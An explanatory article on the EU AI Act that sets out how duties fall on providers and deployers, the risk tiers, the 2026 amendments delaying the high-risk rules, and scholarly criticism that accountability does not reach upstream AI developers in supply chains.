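# Developer responsibility in the EU AI Act and the criticism that accountability does not reach AI developers

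## What the AI Act regulates and what critics say about developers

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a small number of AI practices, sets conditions that certain other systems must meet before anyone sells or uses them, and places separate duties on companies that supply large multi-purpose models. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if they put a system on the EU market or if someone uses the system's output there. It does not cover purely military systems, systems meant only for research, or private, non-professional use.

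Most of the Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses the system in a professional capacity. The 2021 draft called deployers "users". In *Expert opinion* (2022), a critique of the draft for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, Lilian Edwards found that word confusing. She and others proposed "deployer", which the final Act adopted. The Act has no "developer" role. In ordinary language, a developer is whoever builds or trains a model or system. This may or may not be the provider.

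For example, an AI laboratory might train a language model that a software firm uses to build a tool for ranking job applications. The firm sells the tool under its own brand to a retailer, which uses it to draw up shortlists, and an applicant is rejected. The software firm is the tool's provider and the retailer is its deployer. The applicant is an affected person, someone about whom the system helps to decide, and may never learn that the tool exists. The laboratory, upstream of all three, trained the model that shapes the ranking but neither sold nor used the tool. Much of the debate about the Act concerns whether companies in the laboratory's position ever have to answer for how such tools affect people.

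### A product-safety law

The Act borrows its method from EU rules on goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The current version, the New Legislative Framework, dates from 2008, but its core goes back to 1985. *The European Union's AI Act* (Smuha, 2025) describes how authorities had until then written long, unwieldy technical rules for each kind of product, whereas legislators now state only the "essential requirements" and European standards bodies work out the technical detail. The manufacturer checks its own product against the requirements, signs a declaration that it complies, and adds the CE mark, which lets it sell the product anywhere in the EU. For some sensitive products, an independent certifier, called a notified body, has to do the checking.

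For high-risk AI, the provider takes the manufacturer's place. The software firm in the example would have to set up a risk management system, examine its training data for bias, write technical documentation, and build in record-keeping and human oversight. It would then carry out a conformity assessment to check that the tool meets the Act's requirements, which firms do themselves for recruitment software. After that, it would sign the declaration, apply the CE mark, enter the tool in a public EU database and start selling. If the firm has followed the official European standards, authorities presume that it complies, and anyone who disagrees has to prove that it doesn't.

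No public authority approves the tool before it is sold, though national market surveillance authorities can investigate later and order a system off the market. Smuha contrasts this with medicines, which regulators vet before sale. Among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only certain biometric systems need an outside certifier.

Evidence from toy safety raises doubts about self-certification. Smuha cites a comparison by Larson and Jordan of the EU, where makers certify their own toys, and the United States, where a third party must. Over two years, recalls were 9 to 20 times as frequent in the EU. Recall counts also depend on how hard authorities look, so the ratio does not reliably show how many unsafe toys were on sale, and toys are very different from software. Third-party certification can fail too. Smuha describes the PIP breast implant scandal, in which about 40,000 women in France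 received implants filled with industrial silicone, although a reputable German certifier had approved them. The certifier had audited the company's quality management system, as the rules allowed, without inspecting the implants. An outside check is therefore not enough if it covers only paperwork, and the AI Act relies heavily on providers' internal systems for managing quality and risk.

Legislators chose this model partly because the EU's powers are limited. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules for the sake of the single market. Edwards accepted in 2022 that fundamentally changing the Act's structure was already implausible, and wrote partly for countries that might otherwise copy the model.

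### Risk tiers and general-purpose models

What a provider must do depends mostly on what the system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law, distinguishes four levels of risk:

- Unacceptable risk: the Act bans the practice. One example is social scoring, where someone rates people by their behaviour or character and they then suffer for it in an unrelated part of life.
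- High risk: the provider must meet the essential requirements before sale. Software that sorts CVs for recruiters is in this tier.
- Limited risk: people must be told certain things. The provider of a chatbot, for instance, has to make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine.
- Minimal risk: the Act adds no new duties. Spam filters are the usual example.

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system serves a use on the Act's list, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The second is when the system is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as the AI in a surgical robot. A provider whose system is on the list can avoid the high-risk requirements if it decides for itself that the system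 poses no significant risk, but it must document that judgement and register the system.

General-purpose AI models do not fit well into tiers based on use, because the same language model can power both a spam filter and a CV sorter, so the Act covers them in a separate chapter. It requires providers to document the model, comply with copyright law and summarise the training material. Providers of the most capable models have further duties.

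### What applies now and what does not

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose AI models. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, included modest provisions on general-purpose AI in its position of December 2022, just as ChatGPT was drawing public attention. Parliament's position followed on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online. Generative AI was booming by then, and Parliament went further than the Council, asking for risk assessment and transparency duties for the models and remedies for affected people. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

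Entry into force did not mean that companies had to comply at once. Different parts of the Act start to apply on different dates, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed to move some of them. Parliament approved the changes on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports. The resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 or the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes. With these 2026 amendments included, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* runs to August 2028. The main dates are these:

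| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties; fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before August 2026 |
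| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

In December 2026, the bans, the transparency rules and the duties on general-purpose models all apply. The high-risk rules, which contain most of the Act's requirements for providers and deployers, do not. The software firm can sell its recruitment tool today without meeting any of the high-risk requirements. Without the 2026 amendments, it would have had to meet them from August 2026.

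The official reason for the delay, given in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is that the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The standards were indeed late. According to the latest update of the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission asked the standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

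Older systems also have a lasting exemption. If a high-risk system is lawfully on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a private employer's recruitment tool that is on sale in November 2027 and never changes significantly could stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely.

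### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Critics of the Act use "responsible", "accountable" and "liable" loosely, and much of the disagreement depends on which one they mean. For example, a bakery that must tell customers which of its cakes contain nuts is responsible for doing so. It is also accountable, because a food inspector can ask for its records, decide whether they are good enough, and fine the owner or close the shop. If a wrongly labelled cake puts a customer in hospital and the law obliges the bakery to compensate the customer, the bakery is liable.

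A duty, enforcement and compensation for harm can each exist without the others. If no inspector ever visits, the bakery still has its duty but in practice answers to nobody. If the inspector fines the bakery, the customer in hospital gets none of the money. A court might order compensation even if the inspector had found the records in order.

The AI Act mainly covers responsibility and accountability to public authorities. Edwards similarly writes that accountability requires regulators and the public to be able to "ask questions, pass judgement, and enforce sanctions". Compensation comes from other laws, mainly product liability law and national tort law (the law of civil wrongs), so a rejected job applicant who wants money has to look beyond the Act. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models and some systems built on them, can now fine providers of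 those systems, but the fines go into the EU budget. Edwards suggested connecting the Act to liability law, so that a company's liability would depend partly on whether it had diligently met its duties under the Act.

### Five claims about developers

The criticism that accountability doesn't reach AI developers combines several complaints. Most of them appear in Edwards, who was writing about the 2021 proposal and the Council's early changes to it, not the current law. The complaints need to be assessed separately because each can be true without the others. Someone might agree, for instance, that some companies get duties they cannot fulfil, and still think the law is right to start from who sells what.

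1. The law fixes duties by market role and not by who built the system. Had the software firm hired a contractor to write the whole recruitment tool, the firm would still be the provider, because its name is on the product. The contractor, who actually built it, would not be. Edwards objects that the draft looked for a single initial provider, by analogy with a manufacturer, when many systems come out of a tangle of outsourcing, procurement and reused data.

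2. The law assumes a product that is finished at sale. A dishwasher's maker knows best how to make it safe, so it is reasonable to load most of the duties onto the maker at the start. But an AI system may behave differently once it meets new data or a new use, or once someone connects it to other software, and by then the provider has already done its main check.

3. An upstream developer escapes when others repurpose its work. The laboratory may have trained its model with no thought of recruitment. Under the 2021 draft, Edwards argued, a developer in that position could say that it had intended no high-risk use when it supplied its work. The Council's early changes went further and relieved upstream suppliers of general-purpose systems of the high-risk duties. The chapter on general-purpose models came later, so this claim needs testing afresh against the final Act.

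4. Duties fall on parties who cannot carry them out. A company that builds on someone else's model, or simply buys a finished system, often cannot see the training data, lacks the engineers to test the model, and has no contractual right to demand changes. The mismatch can run the other way as well. The provider must design the recruitment tool so that a person can oversee it, but only the retailer can put a competent person in front of the screen and give them time to disagree with it.

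5. People harmed have no route to the developer. This is a complaint about accountability and liability, where the others are about who holds which duty. The rejected applicant has no contract with the retailer's supplier, let alone with the laboratory. Smuha and Edwards both point out that the 2021 proposal gave affected persons no rights at all. The final Act does let people complain to a market surveillance authority, which leaves a narrower question: whether a complaint, or a claim for compensation, can get as far as the company that trained the model.

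## Provider and deployer: who must do what

The complaint that the Act assigns duties by market role depends on how Article 3 defines a provider and a deployer. The 2026 amendments changed neither definition, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with the amendments included.

The earlier hiring example illustrates the definitions. Firm A is the laboratory that trained the language model, firm B is the software company that sells a CV-ranking tool built on it, employer C is the retailer that uses the tool, and D is the rejected applicant.

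*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) sorts the companies in such a chain into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. A is the foundation model provider (a foundation model is much the same as a general-purpose AI model). B is an integrator, and also a fine-tuner if it trains A's model further on its own data. C is the deployer. The Act has no separate roles for integrators and fine-tuners, so what B must do depends on whether it counts as a provider.

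### How the definitions work

Under Article 3(3), a provider is anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it.

The phrase "has developed" covers a company that pays someone else to do all the technical work. "Placing on the market" means supplying something in the EU for the first time in the course of business. "Putting into service" means supplying a system directly to a deployer for first use, or starting to use it oneself. While B's tool is only a prototype on B's own servers, B has done neither, so B is not yet the tool's provider.

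A company can develop a system or commission it, so the provider is usually identified by the name on the system. Fabiano (2025), in *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act*, writes that the provider is whoever markets the system under its own identity, regardless of who coded it. Otherwise a company could hand the coding to a contractor, keep the profits and escape the duties. An inspector can also read a name off a product in seconds, while working out who wrote which part of it could take months. Article 16 therefore requires the provider to put its name and contact address on a high-risk system or its documentation.

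Article 3(4) defines a deployer as anyone "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional purposes. Fabiano takes authority to mean the power to decide whether, when and how to use the system. C chose to screen applicants with B's tool, so C is the deployer. A recruiter on C's staff may use the tool, but does so under C's authority. D might upload a CV to it, but has no say in how C uses it.

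The 2021 draft defined the "user" in almost the same words as the final Act defines the "deployer", so the change of term moved no duties, and "user" in older criticism means the deployer. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, quote a remark by Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius that no obligations for human oversight flow directly from the Act "to a user". That remark is about companies in C's position, which do have a direct duty of human oversight under the final Act.

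### Three hard cases

If B commissions the whole tool from a contractor, B is still the provider. If B instead buys a ready-made ranking tool from the contractor, the contractor is initially the provider, even if the code is identical, because it had already put the tool on sale under its own brand. In either case, B and the contractor must agree in writing what information and technical access B needs to comply.

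In the second case, C's engineers build a ranking tool only for C's own hiring. C does not sell the tool, but "putting into service" includes own use, so C is both provider and deployer. It has to assess the tool and affix a CE mark. The definition of a provider also requires the company's own name or trademark, and an in-house tool may not have a brand. Read literally, this would let C avoid the provider's duties by leaving the tool unnamed, and the words "own use" would have little effect. The safer reading is that a company which starts using its own tool puts it into service as its own.

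In the third case, a consultancy puts its own logo on B's finished tool and sells it, so the Act treats the consultancy as a provider. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) warns companies about this when discussing "API wrappers", software that passes a customer's request to another firm's AI and shows the answer under a new logo. A consultancy can thus take on all of a provider's duties without ever having seen the code. If it resold the tool under B's brand, it would be a distributor, whose main task is to check that the CE mark, the declaration and the instructions are there.

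### What the provider must do

The provider's duties for a high-risk system begin well before sale. B cannot avoid them by declaring its tool low-risk, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, and scoring applicants on their CVs is almost certainly profiling. If B wants to sell the tool after 2 December 2027, when these rules start to apply to recruitment software, its duties arise roughly in this order:

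1. Risk management (Article 9). B identifies the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and estimates how likely and how serious they are. It must design a risk out if it can, control what it cannot remove, and inform deployers about the rest. Suppose the tool marks down people with gaps in their CVs, which hurts parents returning to work. B would first try to stop the tool from using gaps at all, and a warning in the manual would be the last resort. B must test the tool against measures and thresholds that it fixed beforehand, and it repeats the whole exercise throughout the lifecycle. The article covers only risks that B can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. In practice, it is also B that judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

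2. Data (Article 10). The data that B uses to train and test the tool must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, given what the tool is for. A tool trained on CVs from Paris may misjudge applicants in rural Poland. B has to look for biases and correct them. Checking for ethnic bias may require data on ethnicity, which data protection law normally restricts. Article 4a allows B to use such data under strict conditions, one being that B deletes them once it has corrected the bias. B can examine its own CVs in this way, but probably not the data on which A trained the language model.

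3. Technical documentation (Article 11). Before sale, B compiles a file that shows how the tool meets the requirements, in enough detail for an authority to check. It keeps the file up to date and available to authorities for ten years. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

4. Logging (Article 12). The tool must automatically record events while it runs, so that someone can later trace what happened. B keeps any logs under its control for at least six months.

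5. Instructions (Article 13). B tells C what the tool is for, how accurate it is, when it is likely to fail and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. The instructions also describe the human oversight that C should arrange, which B must have designed the tool to allow.

6. Quality management (Article 17). These rules concern the company as well as the tool. B needs written procedures under thirteen headings, including design control, data handling and incident reporting, and must say which managers and staff are responsible for what. A small firm can do this on a smaller scale.

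7. Conformity assessment (Article 43). Kaminski and Selbst divide this into three checks: on the quality management system, on the technical documentation, and on the plan for monitoring the tool after sale. B then signs the declaration of conformity. By signing, it formally assumes responsibility for meeting the requirements, so it cannot later plead that a contractor did the work.

8. Registration (Article 49). B enters itself and the tool in the EU database.

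After the sale, B must correct, withdraw or recall a tool that turns out not to comply, and must show authorities its documents on request. If B is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU.

### Which checks need an outside body

The Act leaves most assessments to the company whose system or use is under assessment.

| Subject of the check | Who carries it out |
|---|---|
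| Claim that a listed system poses no significant risk | The provider, which documents its reasons and registers the system |
| Listed biometric systems | The provider, if it has fully applied official standards or equivalent Commission specifications; otherwise an outside body |
| The other seven listed areas, including recruitment | The provider |
| AI in products under EU safety law | The procedure in that product's own law decides, and this usually means a notified body |
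| Impact on fundamental rights | The deployer, which notifies the authority of the result |

The outside body that assesses a biometric system is normally a notified body, but it is a market surveillance authority if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system. Providers cannot assess these systems themselves for now because most of the official standards are still missing.

Kaminski and Selbst find it surprising that even providers of AI for critical infrastructure may certify themselves. They also report that the EU's data protection bodies asked for third-party checks but did not get them. The Commission can still require outside assessment in the other seven areas without a new law, because Article 43 lets it change the procedure by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation.

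### What the deployer must do

C has less to do than B. Under Article 26, it must follow B's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If C controls the tool's input data, for example by choosing which records to feed it, C must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor how the tool performs. If C has reason to think the tool poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the authority and B (or the distributor) and stop using the tool. Like B, it must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

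C also has to tell people about the system. An employer must inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using high-risk AI in the workplace, but this rule doesn't cover D, who doesn't work for C. Under a separate rule, a deployer that uses a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people. From December 2027, C will therefore have to tell D about its use of the tool, but this duty does not require C to name B or A.

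Public authorities must also register their use of a listed system. If they find that the system itself is not in the database, they must not use it.

Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any company that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. C is exempt because it is an ordinary retailer, but a town council that used the same tool to hire staff would have to carry out the assessment.

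Before first use, the council would have to describe how it will use the tool and how often, which groups this may affect, and what harm they could suffer. It would also have to explain how people will oversee the tool and what the council will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. It would then have to send the results to the market surveillance authority, but would not need the authority's approval. It could reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case or one that the provider has done. The 2026 amendments also let it refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating the material.

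A council can only assess what it knows about, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that deployers depend on system providers for this information, who depend in turn on model providers. Model providers must give companies that build on their models the information those companies need to comply. The article infers that this "arguably" obliges A to look into certain kinds of bias and pass on what it finds. If this is right, the council's duty also creates work for the model's developer. But the Act does not state this obligation explicitly, and A could dispute it.

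### Fines

Article 99 sets three levels of maximum fine. For most companies, each maximum is a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Infringement | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Breach of most duties of providers, deployers, importers and distributors | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover |

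For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure. If B is a small firm with a turnover of €4 million, it can be fined at most €120,000 for breaching its provider duties. If C has a turnover of €2 billion, it could be fined up to €60 million for breaching its shorter list of duties. The 2026 amendments extended the lower limit to somewhat larger firms (small mid-caps), except for fines over banned practices. In each case, the authority must consider how many people the infringement affected, how badly it harmed them, and whether the company acted intentionally or negligently.

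The duty to carry out an impact assessment, in Article 27, is not on the list of duties that carry the €15 million fine. Member states must still provide penalties for any infringement of the Act, so a council that skips its assessment may face a sanction under national law. The Act does not set the amount.

Under the 2026 amendments, authorities can now also fine "providers and operators" that break the rules on cooperating with, and supplying information to, the provider of a high-risk system. These fines could reach developers further up the chain, such as firm A, which is itself the provider of a model. It is less clear that they reach a contractor who only wrote code for B, because that contractor fits none of the roles that the Act groups under "operator".

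Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Act's enforcement framework. But the high-risk rules have been postponed, so no authority can yet fine B for breaching the duties in Article 16.

### When the developer is also the seller

If B builds the whole tool and sells it under its own name, B is both developer and provider. Duties still follow market role in this case, but pointing this out is hardly a criticism, because B has most of the duties. Fabiano counts more than 80 articles that mention providers. That is a crude measure, but the content of the duties supports the same conclusion. B has to design, test, document and certify the tool, while C mostly has to use it properly and report problems.

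In *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) worked with an independent auditor to examine a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. A private vendor had developed and supplied the tool, so the vendor was both developer and provider. The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores each answer separately, and ranks candidates by their weighted total. The vendor had classed the tool as high-risk, and the vendor's tests of the most used scoring models detected no bias by gender or ethnicity.

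The researchers nevertheless found that the vendor's tests and risk management did not fully cover the outsourced human assessors who scored some answers. These assessors saw the whole interview, while the models processed one answer at a time, so the assessors had more cues about who the candidate was and more room for prejudice. Recruiters could not see whether a score came from a model or a person. The vendor had focused more on how accurate and fair its models were than on how the whole process produced a decision.

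This is only one case, on which the researchers were testing their own method of analysis, and confidentiality kept them from publishing the documents and interviews behind their findings. But both organisations cooperated and were said to be committed to responsible AI, so the conditions were better than an inspector can usually expect. The vendor had every duty critics would want a developer to have, yet its risk assessment missed part of the system.

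A firm's market role matters more when several firms build a system. Brännström and colleagues note that customers adapt systems after delivery and that one organisation may be both developer and user, which makes it hard to tell whether a duty falls on the right party. In the hiring example, A is the provider of its model but not of B's tool. B has the duties that apply to the tool as a high-risk system, no matter how much A's training choices affect D's ranking.

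### The complaint that providers carry too much

Other critics think the Act already overburdens providers. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that it overregulates high-risk AI, and that the 2026 amendments mostly postponed the difficulties. The official standards are late, and they are meant to serve sectors as different as healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that works in one may be close to meaningless in another. Too few notified bodies can assess a product under several EU laws at once. A start-up may not know which procedures apply to it. Raposo thinks this uncertainty favours companies with "enough lawyers, money and time", and that rules nobody can apply consistently do little to protect fundamental rights. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* also proposes a more sector-by-sector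 approach to high-risk providers.

The shortage of notified bodies affects makers of biometric systems and regulated products, but not B, which assesses its own tool. The missing standards do affect B. Standards are voluntary, but without them B has to decide for itself what "sufficiently representative" data are, and the authority may disagree. The quality management standard, published the month after Raposo's article, helps with one of B's eight tasks.

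Raposo gives no cost figures, but the Commission estimated in its 2021 proposal that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system costing €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or roughly 5 to 9% of the system's cost in total. It also expected users, now called deployers, to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight where it was needed. On those figures, C's short list of duties could cost more within a few years than B's long one. The estimates predate both the final text and the standards, so they are only a rough guide. They are also averages, and a large vendor can spread the cost of a quality management system over many products, while a start-up with only one product cannot.

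Kaminski and Selbst, by contrast, call the Act "a relatively light-touch approach to accountability and oversight" that relies heavily on providers' good faith. Their clearest example is that a provider can exempt a listed system on its own judgement. They add that injured people have no right to sue under the Act, and that most of the documentation is for authorities rather than the public.

Raposo describes the work a provider must do before it can sell its system, and Kaminski and Selbst describe how little anyone else checks that work. Both descriptions fit B, which must prepare a great deal but may never be inspected. Raposo does not propose moving duties to deployers, and moving the design and testing duties would make little sense because C knows far less about the tool than B does. Finished, sector-specific standards would reduce B's costs without reducing what it is responsible for.

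## The argument that the draft treated AI as a finished product

In March 2022, Edwards argued that the Commission's draft misunderstood how companies make and use AI. The comparison with a dishwasher is the best-known part of that critique, but there is a longer argument behind it. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Product-safety law gives most duties to the original manufacturer, because the manufacturer knows best how to make the product safe.
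2. The safety of an AI system depends heavily on what other companies do with it after its first supplier has let it go.
3. The first supplier of an AI system therefore often doesn't know best.
4. The draft still gave most duties to a single initial provider, and few to the companies that adapt or use the system.
5. Conclusion: the draft put many duties in the wrong place. It also failed to work out which companies should be responsible alone, and which jointly, at each stage of the lifecycle.

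The first premise describes EU law accurately. According to the 2008 decision behind the New Legislative Framework, quoted in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), checking the product should remain "the obligation of the manufacturer alone" because the manufacturer knows the design and production process in detail.

Edwards gives four reasons for the second premise. AI systems change after sale. Several organisations often contribute to a system, partly because smaller companies save time and money by relying on services from Google, Microsoft or Amazon. One system can also serve many purposes. For example, the same facial recognition software could check who enters a prison or track shoppers for advertising. A system may also be only one part of a platform. Facebook uses AI to moderate posts, recommend content, place adverts and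 run searches, and some of those systems may belong to other companies.

The point about platforms is the weakest of the four. If Facebook builds and runs its own moderation system, it is both the first supplier and the user, and nobody knows the system better. Platforms do raise a separate problem, because it is hard to say where one AI system ends and the next begins.

The facial recognition example is stronger. Edwards cites UK disputes over identity checks that, on her account, discriminated against workers of colour, who made up most of Uber's workforce. An error that merely inconveniences someone entering a shop can cost a driver a day's pay, and the company that wrote the software may not know where its customers will use it.

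### From an academic's algorithm to a government service

Edwards illustrates the problem with an imaginary chain of four parties:

1. An academic invents a more efficient way to train models and puts the algorithm online for free.
2. A start-up uses the algorithm in a free service for training models.
3. A cloud company builds a model trained in this way into software that it sells as a service.
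4. A government department buys the software and uses it to serve the public.

Training and testing data come from suppliers around the world, some of which reveal little about how they put the data together.

If the department uses the software to help decide who gets housing benefit, the system becomes high-risk at the fourth link, because the draft listed decisions about public benefits as high-risk. At the first three links it was a training method, a trained model and general office software.

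Suppose the software wrongly rejects many applicants with foreign names. The department is in the best position to notice, because it makes the decisions and receives the complaints. But Edwards points out that it may have no access to the model or the training data, no staff who could assess them, and no right under its licence to alter the system. The cloud company might be able to change the software around the model. The start-up might be able to retrain the model, but it has no contract with the department and may not know the department uses its work. The academic has probably never seen the model.

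The draft left it unclear which of the four had to certify the system. Engler and Renda (2022), in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, a study for the Brussels think tank CEPS, found a further gap. Under draft Article 28, a company that changed a system's purpose became its provider, but read strictly, the article covered only systems that were already high-risk. If the department had merely found a high-risk use for ordinary software, nobody in the chain may have had a high-risk provider's duties. Engler and Renda doubted that the Commission intended this, and the final Act closes the gap.

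The supply chain in this example is hypothetical, and a department can refuse to buy software it cannot inspect. A large ministry can demand documents and test access before it signs. Edwards thinks buyers are highly unlikely to get a contractual right to demand changes, especially when there is a chain of several suppliers. That seems right for a small town council. Engler and Renda are more optimistic, at least about information. They report that technology companies normally explain to customers in some depth how to handle the components they supply.

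Edwards's example shows that the draft could fail, but not how often it would have, because nobody knows how common such chains are. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still describes the evidence on relationships between the organisations involved as relatively underdeveloped.

### What other critics objected to

Other critics had similar worries, but their claims differ from Edwards's and some are much narrower.

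Nine months before Edwards, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPB-EDPS) commented on the draft in *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021). They welcomed the basic method of checking high-risk systems before sale, but objected that the provider's risk assessment would be fairly general because a provider cannot always foresee every use. They wanted the company that uses the system to make a second, more detailed assessment under data protection law, since that company usually decides why and how to process people's data. In the hiring example, B would assess its CV-ranking tool, and C would assess what the tool does to C's own applicants.

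This proposal is more modest than joint responsibility because each company would have its own task. The authorities also asked legislators to clarify each party's responsibilities.

They also noticed that a system can become less safe even if nobody changes it. The draft exempted systems already on the market unless their design or intended purpose changed significantly. But new kinds of cyberattack can also raise a system's risk, and well-founded complaints can reveal a risk that had been missed. The final Act's exemption for older systems still depends on changes to their design, so the objection applies to it too.

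Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted that providers and users were always separate. If someone used GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to write Twitter posts, it was hard to say who provided the "chatbot", and so who had to make sure readers knew a machine was involved. OpenAI could hardly make the model end every text with "#bot", and training it to identify itself convincingly seemed technically daunting. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggested that the draft could drop the distinction between provider and user, but the final Act kept it.

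They also showed how the seller and the buyer of an AI system can both avoid responsibility. Suppose a public authority buys software that scores people's trustworthiness, then treats people with low scores badly. The seller can blame the authority, and the authority can reply that the score was only one factor in its decision. They feared that nobody would be clearly liable. Both examples concern the draft's bans and transparency rules, so the problem wasn't limited to high-risk systems.

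### Seven ways to divide the work

Engler and Renda objected that the draft assumed a "linear" value chain, in which one company supplies a system and another uses it. They described seven arrangements that companies actually use:

| Arrangement | Example | Who can see or control what |
|---|---|---|
| One company builds and uses the system | A warehouse operator's tool for assigning tasks | The company controls everything |
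| A contractor builds the system for a client | Fraud detection inside a bank's software | The client controls the system but may not fully understand it |
| A company sells access to a closed system | A commercial facial recognition app | The seller controls the model; clients see only what goes in and comes out |
| A vendor sells software that trains a model on the client's data | Software that helps US colleges set tuition prices | The vendor knows the code, and the college has the data |
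| A vendor sells a system that keeps learning | Robot arms that collect data as they work | The vendor designs the system, but the client's data can change it |
| One company trains a model and another trains it further | A general chatbot adapted to answer insurance questions | The second company can examine and change the model directly |
| One company combines several systems | Exam software that monitors video, sound and typing | The company that combines them depends on several suppliers |

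The product comparison works well for the warehouse operator and the facial recognition app, but badly for the tuition software. Neither the software's vendor nor the college has both the code and the data, so neither may be able to carry out a full conformity assessment alone. CEPS tested the list in two expert workshops, but the list does not show how common each arrangement is.

The list leaves out companies that only collect or prepare data, because the draft gave them no direct duties. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also found that the draft let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, but gave data brokers no way to collect such data for them.

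Edwards wrote of an "initial" provider, but Engler and Renda took the provider to be, in essence, the last company to develop or integrate a system before someone sells or uses it. Their reading fits the definition better. In the hiring example, B is the provider of the tool, although A did the earlier work. The fourth premise therefore needs correcting, because the draft placed most of its duties on a company in the middle of the chain, rather than the first, and few on the companies on either side.

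### Suppliers that never let go

In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) start from the "problem of many hands". When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied this idea to computer systems in 1996, when the people involved mostly worked for one organisation, which might also have bought in some components. Cobbe and colleagues argue that software now often depends on several organisations, each of which keeps control of its own part. Even a home thermostat may use data from a national weather service, which gets its data from thermometers owned by others.

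Companies in such a chain may know little about anyone more than a step or two away. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon". Suppliers of AI services do little or no checking of who their customers are or what they intend to do, and smaller customers get standard contracts. The chain also keeps changing as companies switch suppliers and data sources.

These findings support Edwards's claim that the first supplier may not know how others use its system. But they also reveal that a company offering a model as an online service keeps control of it, which her comparison with a dishwasher obscures. A dishwasher's maker loses control of the machine when it sells it. The online model stays and runs on the company's servers, so the company can update it or cut off a customer who misuses it. That is a good reason to give such a developer continuing duties, even if it cannot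 foresee every use. The reason is much weaker for models that people can download, since the developer cannot recall the copies.

According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the article shows that often no single organisation could legitimately answer for an algorithm's conclusion. Cobbe and colleagues are more careful, because they accept that one organisation may sometimes be the right one to hold to account. They say it has become much harder to find out who contributed to the result.

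### Cars and medical devices have suppliers too

AI differs from a simple product such as a dishwasher, but product-safety rules also cover much more complicated goods, such as cars. A carmaker buys brakes, chips and software from other companies and sends updates to cars already on the road, yet it is still responsible for the whole car. The same approach can work for AI in medicine. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, describes a tool that looks for signs of cancer in lung X-rays and includes another company's voice recognition model for doctors' comments. In this example, the UK medicines regulator assesses the diagnostic tool, and other regulators can access documents about the models inside it.

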